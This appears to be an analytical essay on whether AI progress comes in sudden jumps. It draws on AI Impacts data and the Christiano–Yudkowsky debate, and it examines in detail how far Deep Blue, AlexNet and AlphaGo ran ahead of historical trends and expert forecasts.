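The first transatlantic telegraph shows that a large jump can be narrow. It took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a 140-character message, that was about two thousand years ahead of trend, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. By the same reasoning, a jump on one AI test is less remarkable than an equally large jump in how much useful work AI can do.

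### Whether AI belongs with other technologies

Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, chess and photograph recognition, jumped ahead by ten years or more, but two trends are too few to show whether AI behaves like other technologies. The group has also reviewed the main arguments that general AI is unusually prone to jumps and finds them unconvincing, though it considers the question open.

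In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a two-part argument for smooth progress. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps should be rare. And if solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. Transformative AI would be extremely valuable, so Christiano expects many people to work on the problems leading up to it and progress to be gradual. Christiano presents both parts as tendencies rather than laws. Big AI applications that came from clever insights in fields where few people were working would seriously challenge this view.

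The historical record gives this argument some support, since jumps were rarer in the measures closest to what people wanted. But Grace lists the direct question of whether more effort makes jumps less likely as still to be investigated. The military cases fit Christiano's argument less well. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced one of the largest jumps on the list. Christiano could answer that the money was spent in a single burst to exploit physics that was only a few years old, and that the argument is about fields where heavy spending is already routine.

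Yudkowsky objects that smooth growth in inputs need not produce smooth growth in abilities. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he gave the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in a squash court in Chicago. An hour earlier, the reactor had been almost good enough to do this, but it was almost useless as a source of power. Similarly, an AI system with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later system need not have 95% of its ability.

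The effects of AI may jump even where its abilities grow smoothly. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little while approval and manufacture take months. An AI system that could also get past those obstacles would suddenly make a large difference.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of humans' brain machinery but have far less than a tenth of humans' impact on the world. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas people who build AI will aim for the abilities they want, so useful intermediate versions should appear. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks the example still proves that a small change in the design of a mind can produce a wide range of abilities.

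Much of the disagreement is about whether the line of research that leads to very powerful AI will be crowded beforehand. Christiano agrees that the case for smooth progress depends on the field being crowded. Yudkowsky doubts that it will be, and compares the situation to investing in fast animals in prehistoric times. In his analogy, a sensible investor would have bred cheetahs, because human intelligence didn't help people go faster until it was advanced enough to build vehicles. Christiano replies that mediocre general AI would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, and would attract investment years before the most powerful systems arrived.

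### EfficientZero as a test case

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about a new result, EfficientZero, an Atari-playing program that Yudkowsky first took as a refutation of Christiano. It learned each game from about two hours of play. The more efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had used 2,000 times as much play but seemed to reach higher scores. Yudkowsky at first believed the true improvement was between tenfold and a hundredfold.

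Yudkowsky also saw that comparing scores could not settle the matter. The useful measure was how much play the previous best method would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern estimated about four times as much, and Christiano relied on that figure in his reply.

Other details made the result look even more ordinary. The record for learning from so little play had belonged to SPR, a program by a small academic group, and MuZero had never held it. EfficientZero largely combined SPR's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead. DeepMind, which seemed not to have cared much about this measure before, published similar results almost immediately.

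Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned whether a fourfold gain counted against Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that it did not, because a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software. Three weeks later, he and Christiano agreed that Christiano had earned some credit, which Yudkowsky called "a Bayes point".

The lack of a jump here is only weak evidence for the argument about important, crowded problems. Few people were working on learning Atari games quickly, and Christiano had said that the argument implied nothing about this case, so a real jump would not have counted much against it. The episode is better evidence that first reports can exaggerate a gain. This one appeared to be up to a hundredfold, but within a day somebody estimated it in the right units and got about fourfold.

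### A prior that a forecaster could defend

The 1.4% figure covers only robust jumps of a century or more, and few AI forecasts depend on jumps that large. For every 20 robust jumps of ten years or more in the study, 14 were a century or more, so scaling up gives roughly 2% of new records. Including the jumps that were not robust gives about 9%. The 2% figure is the better starting point, because most of the non-robust jumps could be ordinary noise around a poorly known trend.

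These rates apply to each new record, and AI records are broken often. If a popular test has a new record every month, a rate of 1.4% per record implies a century-sized jump about every six years. AI Impacts also gives a yearly rate of 0.001 for each trend, or one such jump every thousand years. That is probably too low for AI, because it includes long stretches of history in which very little happened. The monthly calculation is surely too high, because it treats every minor improvement as a new chance of a jump. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rate per record only to major new systems, of which a field might have one or two a year.

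AI Impacts chose trends that looked jumpy, which is a reason to go below 2%. But a result three or four years ahead of trend can make headlines in AI, and jumps of that size must be more common than jumps of ten years, which is a reason to go higher. The study did not count these smaller jumps, so how much higher is guesswork. A forecaster could defend a prior of 2–5% that a major new system represents a real jump on a broad measure in a crowded field, and 10% for a narrow feature that few people have worked on. Forecasters persuaded by Yudkowsky can go higher, but they are relying on an argument about AI rather than on the record of other technologies.

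In the worked example of Bayes' rule, real jumps had a total prior probability of 10%, with 7% for a level jump and 3% for a doubled slope. If those priors were 2% and 1%, the same surprising result would bring the mean date forward by 1.2 years instead of 2.3. The chance of reaching the milestone within ten years would rise from 1% to 6%, instead of from 3% to 12%. A doubled slope accounts for about a third of the probability of a real jump in both versions. That share is within the range of 16% to 70% from AI Impacts' trends, but the range is so wide that a forecaster could reasonably choose a much larger or smaller one.

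## How far above trend were Deep Blue and AlexNet?

AlexNet was further ahead of its trend than Deep Blue. It came three to six years early, depending on the scale, while Deep Blue beat Kasparov within a few years of the date a good chart of chess ratings would have given. Deep Blue's victory was the bigger news story, though. IBM's press room at the 1997 match had space for 90 people, and more than 300 journalists eventually got accreditation, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. AlexNet's victory in 2012 was at first news mainly to researchers.

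### Forty years of forecasts for chess

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They had no trend to extend, since the first complete chess program dates from about that year. A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) puts the best machine of 1956 at 800 Elo points, a beginner's rating, and Deep Blue at just over 2,700. Programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year to cover that distance in ten years, but they actually gained about 46.

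David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 against a program called Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Between those dates, he made bolder predictions. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes his view that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The International Master title requires a rating of 2,400, which a machine called Hitech passed in 1988.

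Levy had already tried a different method in 1986, when he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world champion level in 1994. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a computer chess championship estimated when a computer would defeat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion, reports these results from a book that Levy co-wrote. The table compares these and other forecasts with the actual year, 1997.

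| Made in | Forecaster | Predicted year | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | 1967 | 30 years too soon |
| 1986 | Levy, extending past ratings | 1994 | 3 years too soon |
| 1989 | Survey of 43 people, median | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
| 1989 | The same survey, mean | 2005 | 8 years too late |
| 1989 | Levy, answering the survey | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 1998 | Correct |
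| 1990 | Builders of Deep Blue's predecessor | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years too soon |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years too late |

(The mean leaves out people who answered "never". Kurzweil's forecast comes from AGIRecord, a website that grades predictions about AI.)

Levy's trend line was much more accurate than Levy's own judgment three years later. It was no more accurate than the survey median, but a forecaster who asked only one of the 43 respondents could have been given an answer of 1994, 2014 or never.

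Hyatt's is the most instructive of the wrong forecasts. Hyatt, who had written the former computer world champion Cray Blitz, gave 2000 as his forecast in 1989. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on one problem: his program could not tell whether a lone advanced pawn would win the game or be captured. He concluded that the solution was further away than most people had thought. He was right that the problem was hard, but a machine could become champion without solving it.

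Deep Blue's builders erred in the other direction. In 1990 their machine, Deep Thought, examined about 750,000 positions per second. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) described plans for a successor that would examine a billion, and projected a rating of 3,400 from the past relation between speed and strength. The projection depended on reaching that speed, but the hardware was late, and in 1997 Deep Blue typically examined 100 to 200 million positions per second.

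### Which curve Deep Blue belongs on

The best-known record of computer chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members play thousands of games between commercial programs on standard hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the top rating on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 Elo points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump on the list equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

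This does not show that Deep Blue was on trend, because the SSDF never listed it. The SSDF tests commercial programs on computers that people can own, and Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. If it is added to the SSDF chart anyway, it looks like a large jump. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* does this and marks Deep Blue at 2,900, a figure it calls a bit arbitrary. The top program on the SSDF list first passed 2,900 in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Deep Blue would then be nine years early, but most of that lead came from running on a supercomputer instead of a desktop.

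The SSDF curve is the right one for forecasting when anyone will be able to buy a program as strong as the champion. Forecasting when some machine will beat the champion requires the record for the best machine on any hardware, which rose a little more slowly. L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994, three years before the match, that the best machines had gained roughly 40 points a year since 1960. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) got 37.6 points a year for 1957 to 2019 in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

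Hsu and colleagues implied in 1990 that Deep Thought was about 300 points below Kasparov's best rating. Using Coles's rate of 40 points a year, a forecaster could have estimated that the gap would close in seven and a half years, around the start of 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, about half a year earlier than that.

Deep Blue looks late on other versions of the curve. It won three years after the date from Levy's line. On Moravec's chart, machines follow a nearly straight line up to Deep Thought 2 in the early 1990s, and Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Deep Blue is well below that line. The fair comparisons therefore range from half a year early to a few years late, so the match is best explained as a threshold crossing.

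A steady curve can hide a lot of effort. IBM lists the speeds of the machines that led to Deep Blue:

| Machine | First played | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 100–200 million |

The Deep Blue team's rule of thumb was 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed. From 1991 to 1997 the speed rose about 27-fold, which by that rule is worth nearly 290 points, or 48 a year. The team had to keep multiplying its computing power for Deep Blue's rating to rise in a straight line. A forecaster who extended the line was also assuming that IBM would keep paying for these increases.

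Better software could also have reached Kasparov's level. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a much later chess program would have done so on an ordinary PC from 1994, though nobody at the time knew how to write such a program.

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 58% against Kasparov in 1997, which corresponds to a lead of 58 points under the exact Elo formula. But with two wins, three draws and one loss, the standard error of that score is about 14 percentage points. So a rough 95% range for Deep Blue's true expected score is 30% to 86%, or from 145 Elo points behind Kasparov to 320 ahead.

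At 40 points a year, this range covers almost twelve years of progress. The match alone is consistent with Deep Blue being anywhere from more than three years behind Kasparov's level to eight years ahead of it.

If half of all games were draws, a machine exactly as strong as Kasparov would win 39% of six-game matches outright, and one 100 Elo points weaker would still win about 10%. Deep Blue and Kasparov would have had to play about a hundred games to measure the gap between them to within 50 points. Regan observes that all the notable matches between people and computers over forty years add up to only a few hundred games.

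The improvement since the 1996 match is just as uncertain. Deep Blue lost that match 4–2, which corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's. Going from 120 points behind to 58 ahead looks like a gain of almost 180 points in fifteen months, or more than four years of ordinary progress, but the margin of error on that gain is about 300 points.

IBM's engineers had more than doubled the number of chips in Deep Blue and redesigned how it judged positions, partly in response to mistakes it had made against Kasparov. By the team's own rule, doubling the speed should add about 60 points. The redesign may well have added more, but twelve games are too few to tell.

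Regan tried to get more information from the same games by rating the moves instead of the results. Each match has about 200 usable moves for each side. A strong modern program evaluates each move, and a statistical model converts the errors into an Elo rating. The 1996 machine rated 2,915 ± 200 and the 1997 machine 2,850 ± 190. The 1996 machine rated slightly higher even though it lost its match, but the difference is well within the error. Kasparov rated about 2,600 in both matches, including the one he won. The method probably overrates machines, because it partly measures how closely a player resembles the evaluating program.

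Later matches are better evidence that Deep Blue had only just reached the champion's level. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, collected top programs' results against players rated 2,700 or higher and found seven drawn matches in a row. These were different machines from Deep Blue, which IBM had retired. But if computers had become much stronger than people in 1997, we would expect them to have been winning easily by 2003.

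Sonas, a chess statistician, made the opposite mistake. He concluded that top players were improving about as fast as computers and that computers might never overtake them. Yet his own article reports that the top program on the SSDF rating list had first passed 2,600 about four years earlier and 2,800 that July, which is the usual gain of 50 points a year. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Seven draws were weak evidence of how fast computers were improving, and the rating list gave forecasters a much better measure.

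### The jump that few people noticed

The SSDF list contains one clear jump. In 2008 the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead with a record that AI Impacts puts four years ahead of trend. This is further ahead than any fair comparison puts Deep Blue, but computers were already stronger than every human player, so the record crossed no threshold that the public cared about.

Part of the jump came from a change in the hardware used for testing. The SSDF had begun to move its programs to a new computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a big jump for Rybka, so it really was much better than its predecessors.

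A rough calculation separates the effect of the new computer from that of the software. Rybka was four years ahead of trend one year after the last record, so at 50 points a year it had gained about 250 points. If it benefited from the new computer as much as the average program did, the computer accounts for about 120 of those points and the software for the other 130. The software alone would have put Rybka a little over a year and a half ahead of trend.

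The jump did not lead to faster progress. In 2013, Grace saw no general improvement on the lists since Rybka's arrival. That pause is not visible over a longer period, as the SSDF's top rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, an average of 47 points a year. A forecaster who had ignored the 2008 record and assumed the earlier rate of progress would continue would have done well.

### AlexNet on three scales

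The ImageNet contest measured *top-5 error*, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses, out of 1,000 categories, matched the official label. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph may show a dog, a ball and a sofa but have only one label. The best programs had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4% in 2012.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump on three scales. The first is the error rate, on which every percentage point counts the same. The second is its logarithm, on which every halving counts the same. The third is its reciprocal, which is the number of pictures a program classifies per error.

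| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain 2010–11 | Gain 2011–12 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm, in halvings | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Reciprocal, in pictures per error | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

AlexNet cut the error rate by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend. The same calculation puts AlexNet 4.1 years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate and 5.7 years ahead using its reciprocal.

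Grace warns that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure. In chess, if engineers keep doubling a computer's speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a roughly straight line.

AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate, because cutting it from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A straight line on the raw scale would also reach zero errors by late 2022.

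How far above trend a result looks also depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who pays people to correct a program's labels cares about the raw error rate, because the cost of corrections is proportional to it. Someone who wants a machine to work alone for long periods cares about how much it gets done between errors, which is the reciprocal of the error rate. They could reasonably disagree about whether the same result was three years early or six.

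### A trend made from two points

The short record is a bigger problem than the scale. The contest began in 2010, so there are only two scores from before AlexNet. A straight line and countless curves all fit any two points exactly, so we can't tell from them which shape is right or how much the scores normally vary. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

Suppose that the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better or worse.

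| Best error rate in 2011 | Years ahead, error rate | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

If the 2011 error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet would have been a discontinuity of more than ten years on the reciprocal scale. If it had been one point lower, AlexNet would have been a year and a half ahead of trend on the raw scale and hardly worth discussing.

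The test had about 100,000 pictures, so luck in which ones were chosen would rarely move a score by more than a third of a point. But the best score also depends on who enters. If a strong team skips a year or finishes its program a month after the deadline, that year's best score could easily change by a full point.

Even AlexNet's score has two versions. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses 15.3%, from a variant trained on extra images. That score would raise the reciprocal figure from 5.7 years to about 7.

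A sensible forecaster in 2012 would have written "a few years ahead, possibly ten" and looked for other evidence.

### What came after AlexNet

If AlexNet had been only a level jump, its lead over the old trend would have stayed constant, and the 2013 winner would have had an error rate of 14% to 16%, depending on the scale. Its actual rate was 11.7%, according to the contest's own history. The best program in 2014 got down to 6.7%. In 2015 a program reached about 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% achieved by the more accurate of two people who had trained for the task.

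| Scale | Years ahead of the 2010–11 trend in 2012 | In 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 5 |
| Logarithm | 4 | 16 |
| Reciprocal | 6 | 52 |

The exact figures for 2015 are unreliable because they extend a two-point trend for four years. But the lead grew on every scale, and it would still have grown if the 2011 score had been off by a point in either direction. On the logarithmic scale, programs improved by 0.13 halvings a year before AlexNet and 0.62 a year afterward, so AlexNet's gain of 0.65 looks unusual only when compared with the years before it.

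Progress in the ImageNet contest became faster after AlexNet. The 2013 score, one year later, was enough to make it unlikely that AlexNet was only a one-time gain followed by a return to the earlier rate.

The change in slope came with a change of method. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on visual features that people designed by hand, such as ways of describing edges and textures, while AlexNet learned its features from the pictures. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used the same kind of network as AlexNet, according to the contest's history.

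### Why a modest jump marked a large change

A new method usually breaks a record soon after it becomes good enough. If its developers enter a competition every year, its first win will probably be narrow, however much the method can improve later. The size of the first win depends mostly on when somebody first enters a good version, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the method will improve.

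The runner-up in 2012, which used the older approach, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Plotted separately, the older methods went from 28.2% to 25.8% to 26.2% and seemed to have stalled, which the record alone doesn't show. Neural networks had only one point on this chart, but they had a long history elsewhere, as aircraft did before they could cross the Atlantic.

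An observer could have found that record before the contest. In 1998 LeNet, a similar neural network, read handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third. That year a neural network from a Swiss laboratory won a contest for recognizing German traffic signs and was more accurate than the people who took the test. AlexNet cut the previous best ImageNet error rate by 36%, which is close to the reduction in speech errors, so it was not an outlier by that standard.

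So AlexNet partly continued a trend that had gone unobserved, though the case for this is weaker than it was for transatlantic flight. Anyone could have compared an aircraft's speed with a ship's, but success with a few dozen kinds of traffic sign did not imply any particular error rate on a thousand categories of photograph. Neural networks had also disappointed people before. A forecaster who knew about the earlier wins should have taken the possibility of an upset in 2012 seriously, but could not have used them to predict the date.

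A separate curve for each method would have revealed the change better than the contest record did, because it would have shown the older approach stalling. So would a count of the different tests on which neural networks had overtaken the previous best method, which was already rising in 2011.

The most useful measure would have been how much a method improves with more data and computing power. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in their 2012 paper on AlexNet that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster graphics chips and bigger datasets. Both were already being developed, and AlexNet had needed only two video-game graphics cards. A forecaster who read that claim and believed it had a reason to expect a slope change a year before the scores confirmed it.

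Deep Blue also got better with more computing power, but that relationship was decades old and already part of the trend. Its methods were much harder for other researchers to adopt than AlexNet's, because IBM had built both its chips and the roughly 8,000 features they used to evaluate positions specifically for chess.

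## AlphaGo and the forecasts for computer Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* suggested that computers might need "a hundred years" to beat people at Go, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later. By 2015 the forecasts were much shorter, but several experts still expected a computer victory to take another ten years.

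The trend in the public record of games suggested an earlier date, around 2018 or 2019. That puts AlphaGo about three years ahead of trend, near the low end of the range for AlexNet. Much of the lead came from hardware and staff that no earlier Go program had, though new methods also contributed.

### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, usually written 1p to 9p.

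When two players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board as a handicap. One amateur grade is worth about one stone, so a 2-dan player with three stones should have a roughly even chance against a 5-dan. Handicaps let forecasters measure the strength of a program that would lose every game played without one.

Nick Wedd kept the standard record of public games between people and leading programs. To put them all on one scale, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 1p as an amateur of 6⅓ dan and counts each further professional grade as a third of a stone, so that a 9p is 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½. If a program and a professional are evenly matched at that handicap, then

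program's rank = professional's rank − (n − ½)

A program that is an even match for a 9p with four stones is therefore about 5.5 dan.

### The record up to late 2015

Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace's 2013 survey of progress in algorithms. Zen, one of the strongest programs, had gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online server where people and programs play.

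Progress in computer Go was uneven. A Taiwanese foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, including more than a million dollars for a win without a handicap, but no program won that prize. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all in another three years.

The effect of faster computers also changed over time. Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, explains that the best programs of the early 2000s could make little use of them. In 2006 researchers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program plays out many partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that lead to the most wins. More computing power then allowed more trial games, which improved play. Grace found that each doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points,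 with smaller gains at higher levels.

The table covers some of the most informative games, using Wedd's conversion and an assumed rate of progress of one stone a year. The 2008 game is from Diamond, and the others are from Wedd's list on computer-go.info.

| Date | Result | Estimated rank of program | Stones short of 9 dan | Projected champion level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo beat an 8p with 9 stones | 0.2 dan | 8.8 | 2017 |
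| Dec 2011 | Zen beat a 9p with 6 stones | 3.5 dan | 5.5 | 2017 |
| Mar 2012 | Zen beat a 9p with 4 stones | 5.5 dan | 3.5 | 2015 |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram beat a 9p with 4 stones; Crazy Stone lost to the same player with 3 | 6 dan | 3.0 | 2018 |
| Nov 2015 | DolBaram lost to a 7p with 4 and 5 stones, and won with 6 | 3.3 dan | 5.7 | 2021 |

The same rate of progress gives dates from 2015 to 2021, depending on the starting game. The starting games in the last two rows are eight months apart and include the same program, but the forecast dates differ by three years. Most of these estimates rest on one or two games, and a win shows only that the program was probably at least that strong.

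The forecast depends as much on how MoGo's strength is converted to a grade. The professional who lost to MoGo in 2008 judged it to be 2 or 3 dan, roughly two to three grades above the figure from Wedd's formula. If programs had improved by one stone a year from that level, they would have reached champion level around 2014 or 2015 instead of 2017.

Forecasts based on online ranks are no steadier. Zen was 4 dan on KGS in October 2011, according to American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011), and 5 dan by February 2012, according to Leitl's *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (2012). Later in 2012 it reached 6 dan in very fast games. If Zen gained one grade a year, these ranks would put it at 9 dan in late 2016, early 2016 and 2015 respectively.

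The rank of 9p also covers players of widely varying strength. The 9p in the March 2015 games was Cho Chikun, who had been the world's best player from 1979 to 1987 and in the top ten until 1999, according to University of Alberta notes. Lee Sedol was probably stronger than Cho was by then. If the difference was one stone, every date in the table should be a year later.

Extrapolating the long-run rate from the March 2015 games gives 2018, or 2019 with the extra stone. Later in 2015 another 9p beat Zen while giving it four stones, which points to a somewhat later date. A careful forecaster would have put a wide range around these dates, perhaps 2016 to 2024. The late end allows for a possible slowdown in progress. Programs were beating 9p players with four stones in 2012, and they still needed four in early 2015. If they had gained one stone in those three years, the remaining three stones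 would have taken nine more years.

### What people predicted

Several people put forecasts on record before AlphaGo. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reviewed some of them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay published between AlphaGo's two matches.

| Made in | Forecaster | Predicted year | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *New York Times* | Perhaps 2097 | 81 years too late |
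| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, extending past progress | 2015 | 1 year too soon |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who built a champion poker program | By 2020 | Correct |

Yamashita, a Go programmer, did best with the simplest method, as Levy had in chess. But Yamashita was also lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that anyone who had repeated the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. Yamashita's line reached champion level at nearly the right time, but the program that reached that level then was AlphaGo, from a laboratory that had not been on the chart, rather than any of the programs on the line.

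Bostrom's forecast in *Superintelligence* used the same rate as Grace's data, about one dan a year. At that rate, a ten-year wait implies that the champion was ten stones ahead of programs, but programs were already beating 9p players with a four-stone handicap. Bostrom may have expected the last few stones to be the hardest to gain. Coulom's estimate is easier to defend because it is close to what the slow progress from 2012 to 2015 implied.

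People at DeepMind and elsewhere later said that experts had expected AlphaGo's win to be a decade or more away. Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed the experts properly, and that Bowling and others had disagreed with Coulom well before the news. About a year earlier, specialists at a game AI gathering had generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

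That last view was the most useful because it attached a condition to the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that in early 2015 a forecaster gave small teams a 10% chance of beating the champion by the end of 2016, and a large company a 60% chance if it seriously tried. With a 25% chance that a company would try, the overall forecast would be 22.5%. In November 2015, as Diamond recounts, articles reported that both Google and Facebook were developing Go programs. Those articles should have moved the forecast most of the way to 60%, two months before anyone announced a result.

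There was also public evidence that a better method was coming. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported training a neural network to imitate the moves in a database of professional games. It did not search ahead, but it beat GNU Go, a traditional searching program, in 86% of games. That month *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players (the Chessprogramming wiki lists both the paper and the headline). GNU Go was far from the strongest program, so the result did not show when computers would beat the best humans, but it was a reason to expect that the slow progress of the previous three years would not last.

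### The match against Fan Hui

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most others. A *value network* estimates who is winning from a position, so the program does not have to rely only on playing games out to the end. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games from KGS and then had it improve by playing against itself.

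DeepMind tested AlphaGo in private from October 5 to 9, 2015, against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion. Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed, after signing a non-disclosure agreement before he was told what the job was. The players had an hour each plus overtime for the game each morning, and played a faster game each afternoon. AlphaGo won all five morning games and three of the five afternoon games.

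Manning's report, in Diamond's insert, describes several serious mistakes by Fan, including one in a third game that he should have been able to win. Manning had lost a game to AlphaGo beforehand and was not convinced that it played at a professional level. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied the games, thought AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan but doubted that it could challenge the best players.

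The result became public on January 27, 2016, when Huang announced it to other Go programmers in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Huang, 2016). Go players found it very shocking, according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*.

On Wedd's scale, though, the result was not far above trend. A 2p is about 6.7 dan. AlphaGo won eight of the ten games, which corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points, and DeepMind's paper treats 230 points as roughly one amateur grade. That makes AlphaGo about 7.7 dan in October 2015. A trend line that starts at 6 dan in March and rises one stone a year reaches 6.6 dan by then, so AlphaGo was about one year ahead.

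The January result was impressive partly because it was the first time a program had beaten a professional in an even match on the full board. Previous public tests against professionals had all involved handicaps, which are less newsworthy.

### The match against Lee Sedol

Brundage made a forecast in an essay published in late February, about ten days before the second match. DeepMind had measured how much AlphaGo improved with more graphics processors (GPUs) at two seconds a move. Brundage extended that relationship to about five minutes a move, which was closer to match conditions, and estimated that AlphaGo would play at Lee's level, around 3500 Elo.

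Going from two seconds to five minutes is a 150-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Since the largest version was already well over 3000 Elo, Brundage's projection needed fewer than 70 points per doubling, less than the 100 Grace had found for earlier programs. The projection also left out any improvements to the program, though DeepMind was working on every part of it and had hired Fan Hui to help. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance.

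AlphaGo won the match in Seoul by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move, the 78th, that AlphaGo's search had not predicted.

With only five games, AlphaGo would have won at least four about 19% of the time even if it and Lee Sedol had been equally strong. Later results removed the doubt. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0 in May 2017. It also beat a team of five leading professionals who were allowed to consult each other.

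The trend line puts programs at 6 dan in March 2015 and 7 dan in March 2016. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional (9p), without a handicap, so it was at least two years ahead of trend. If Lee was a stone stronger than an ordinary 9p, AlphaGo was three years ahead, and if the 4–1 score also reflects a real difference in strength, it was four years ahead.

A game from the same month gives a similar estimate. On March 23, Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi, another 9-dan professional, with three handicap stones, which puts Zen at 6.5 dan or better. That would make AlphaGo about two and a half stones stronger than Zen, one of its best rivals, or more if Lee was stronger than Kobayashi.

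None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the slow progress of 2012 to 2015, when programs gained one stone every three years, would put AlphaGo eight years ahead of trend, or eleven if Lee was a stone above 9 dan. The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early therefore relies on using those three slow years to set the trend instead of the previous thirty.

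### Adjusting for hardware, staff and data

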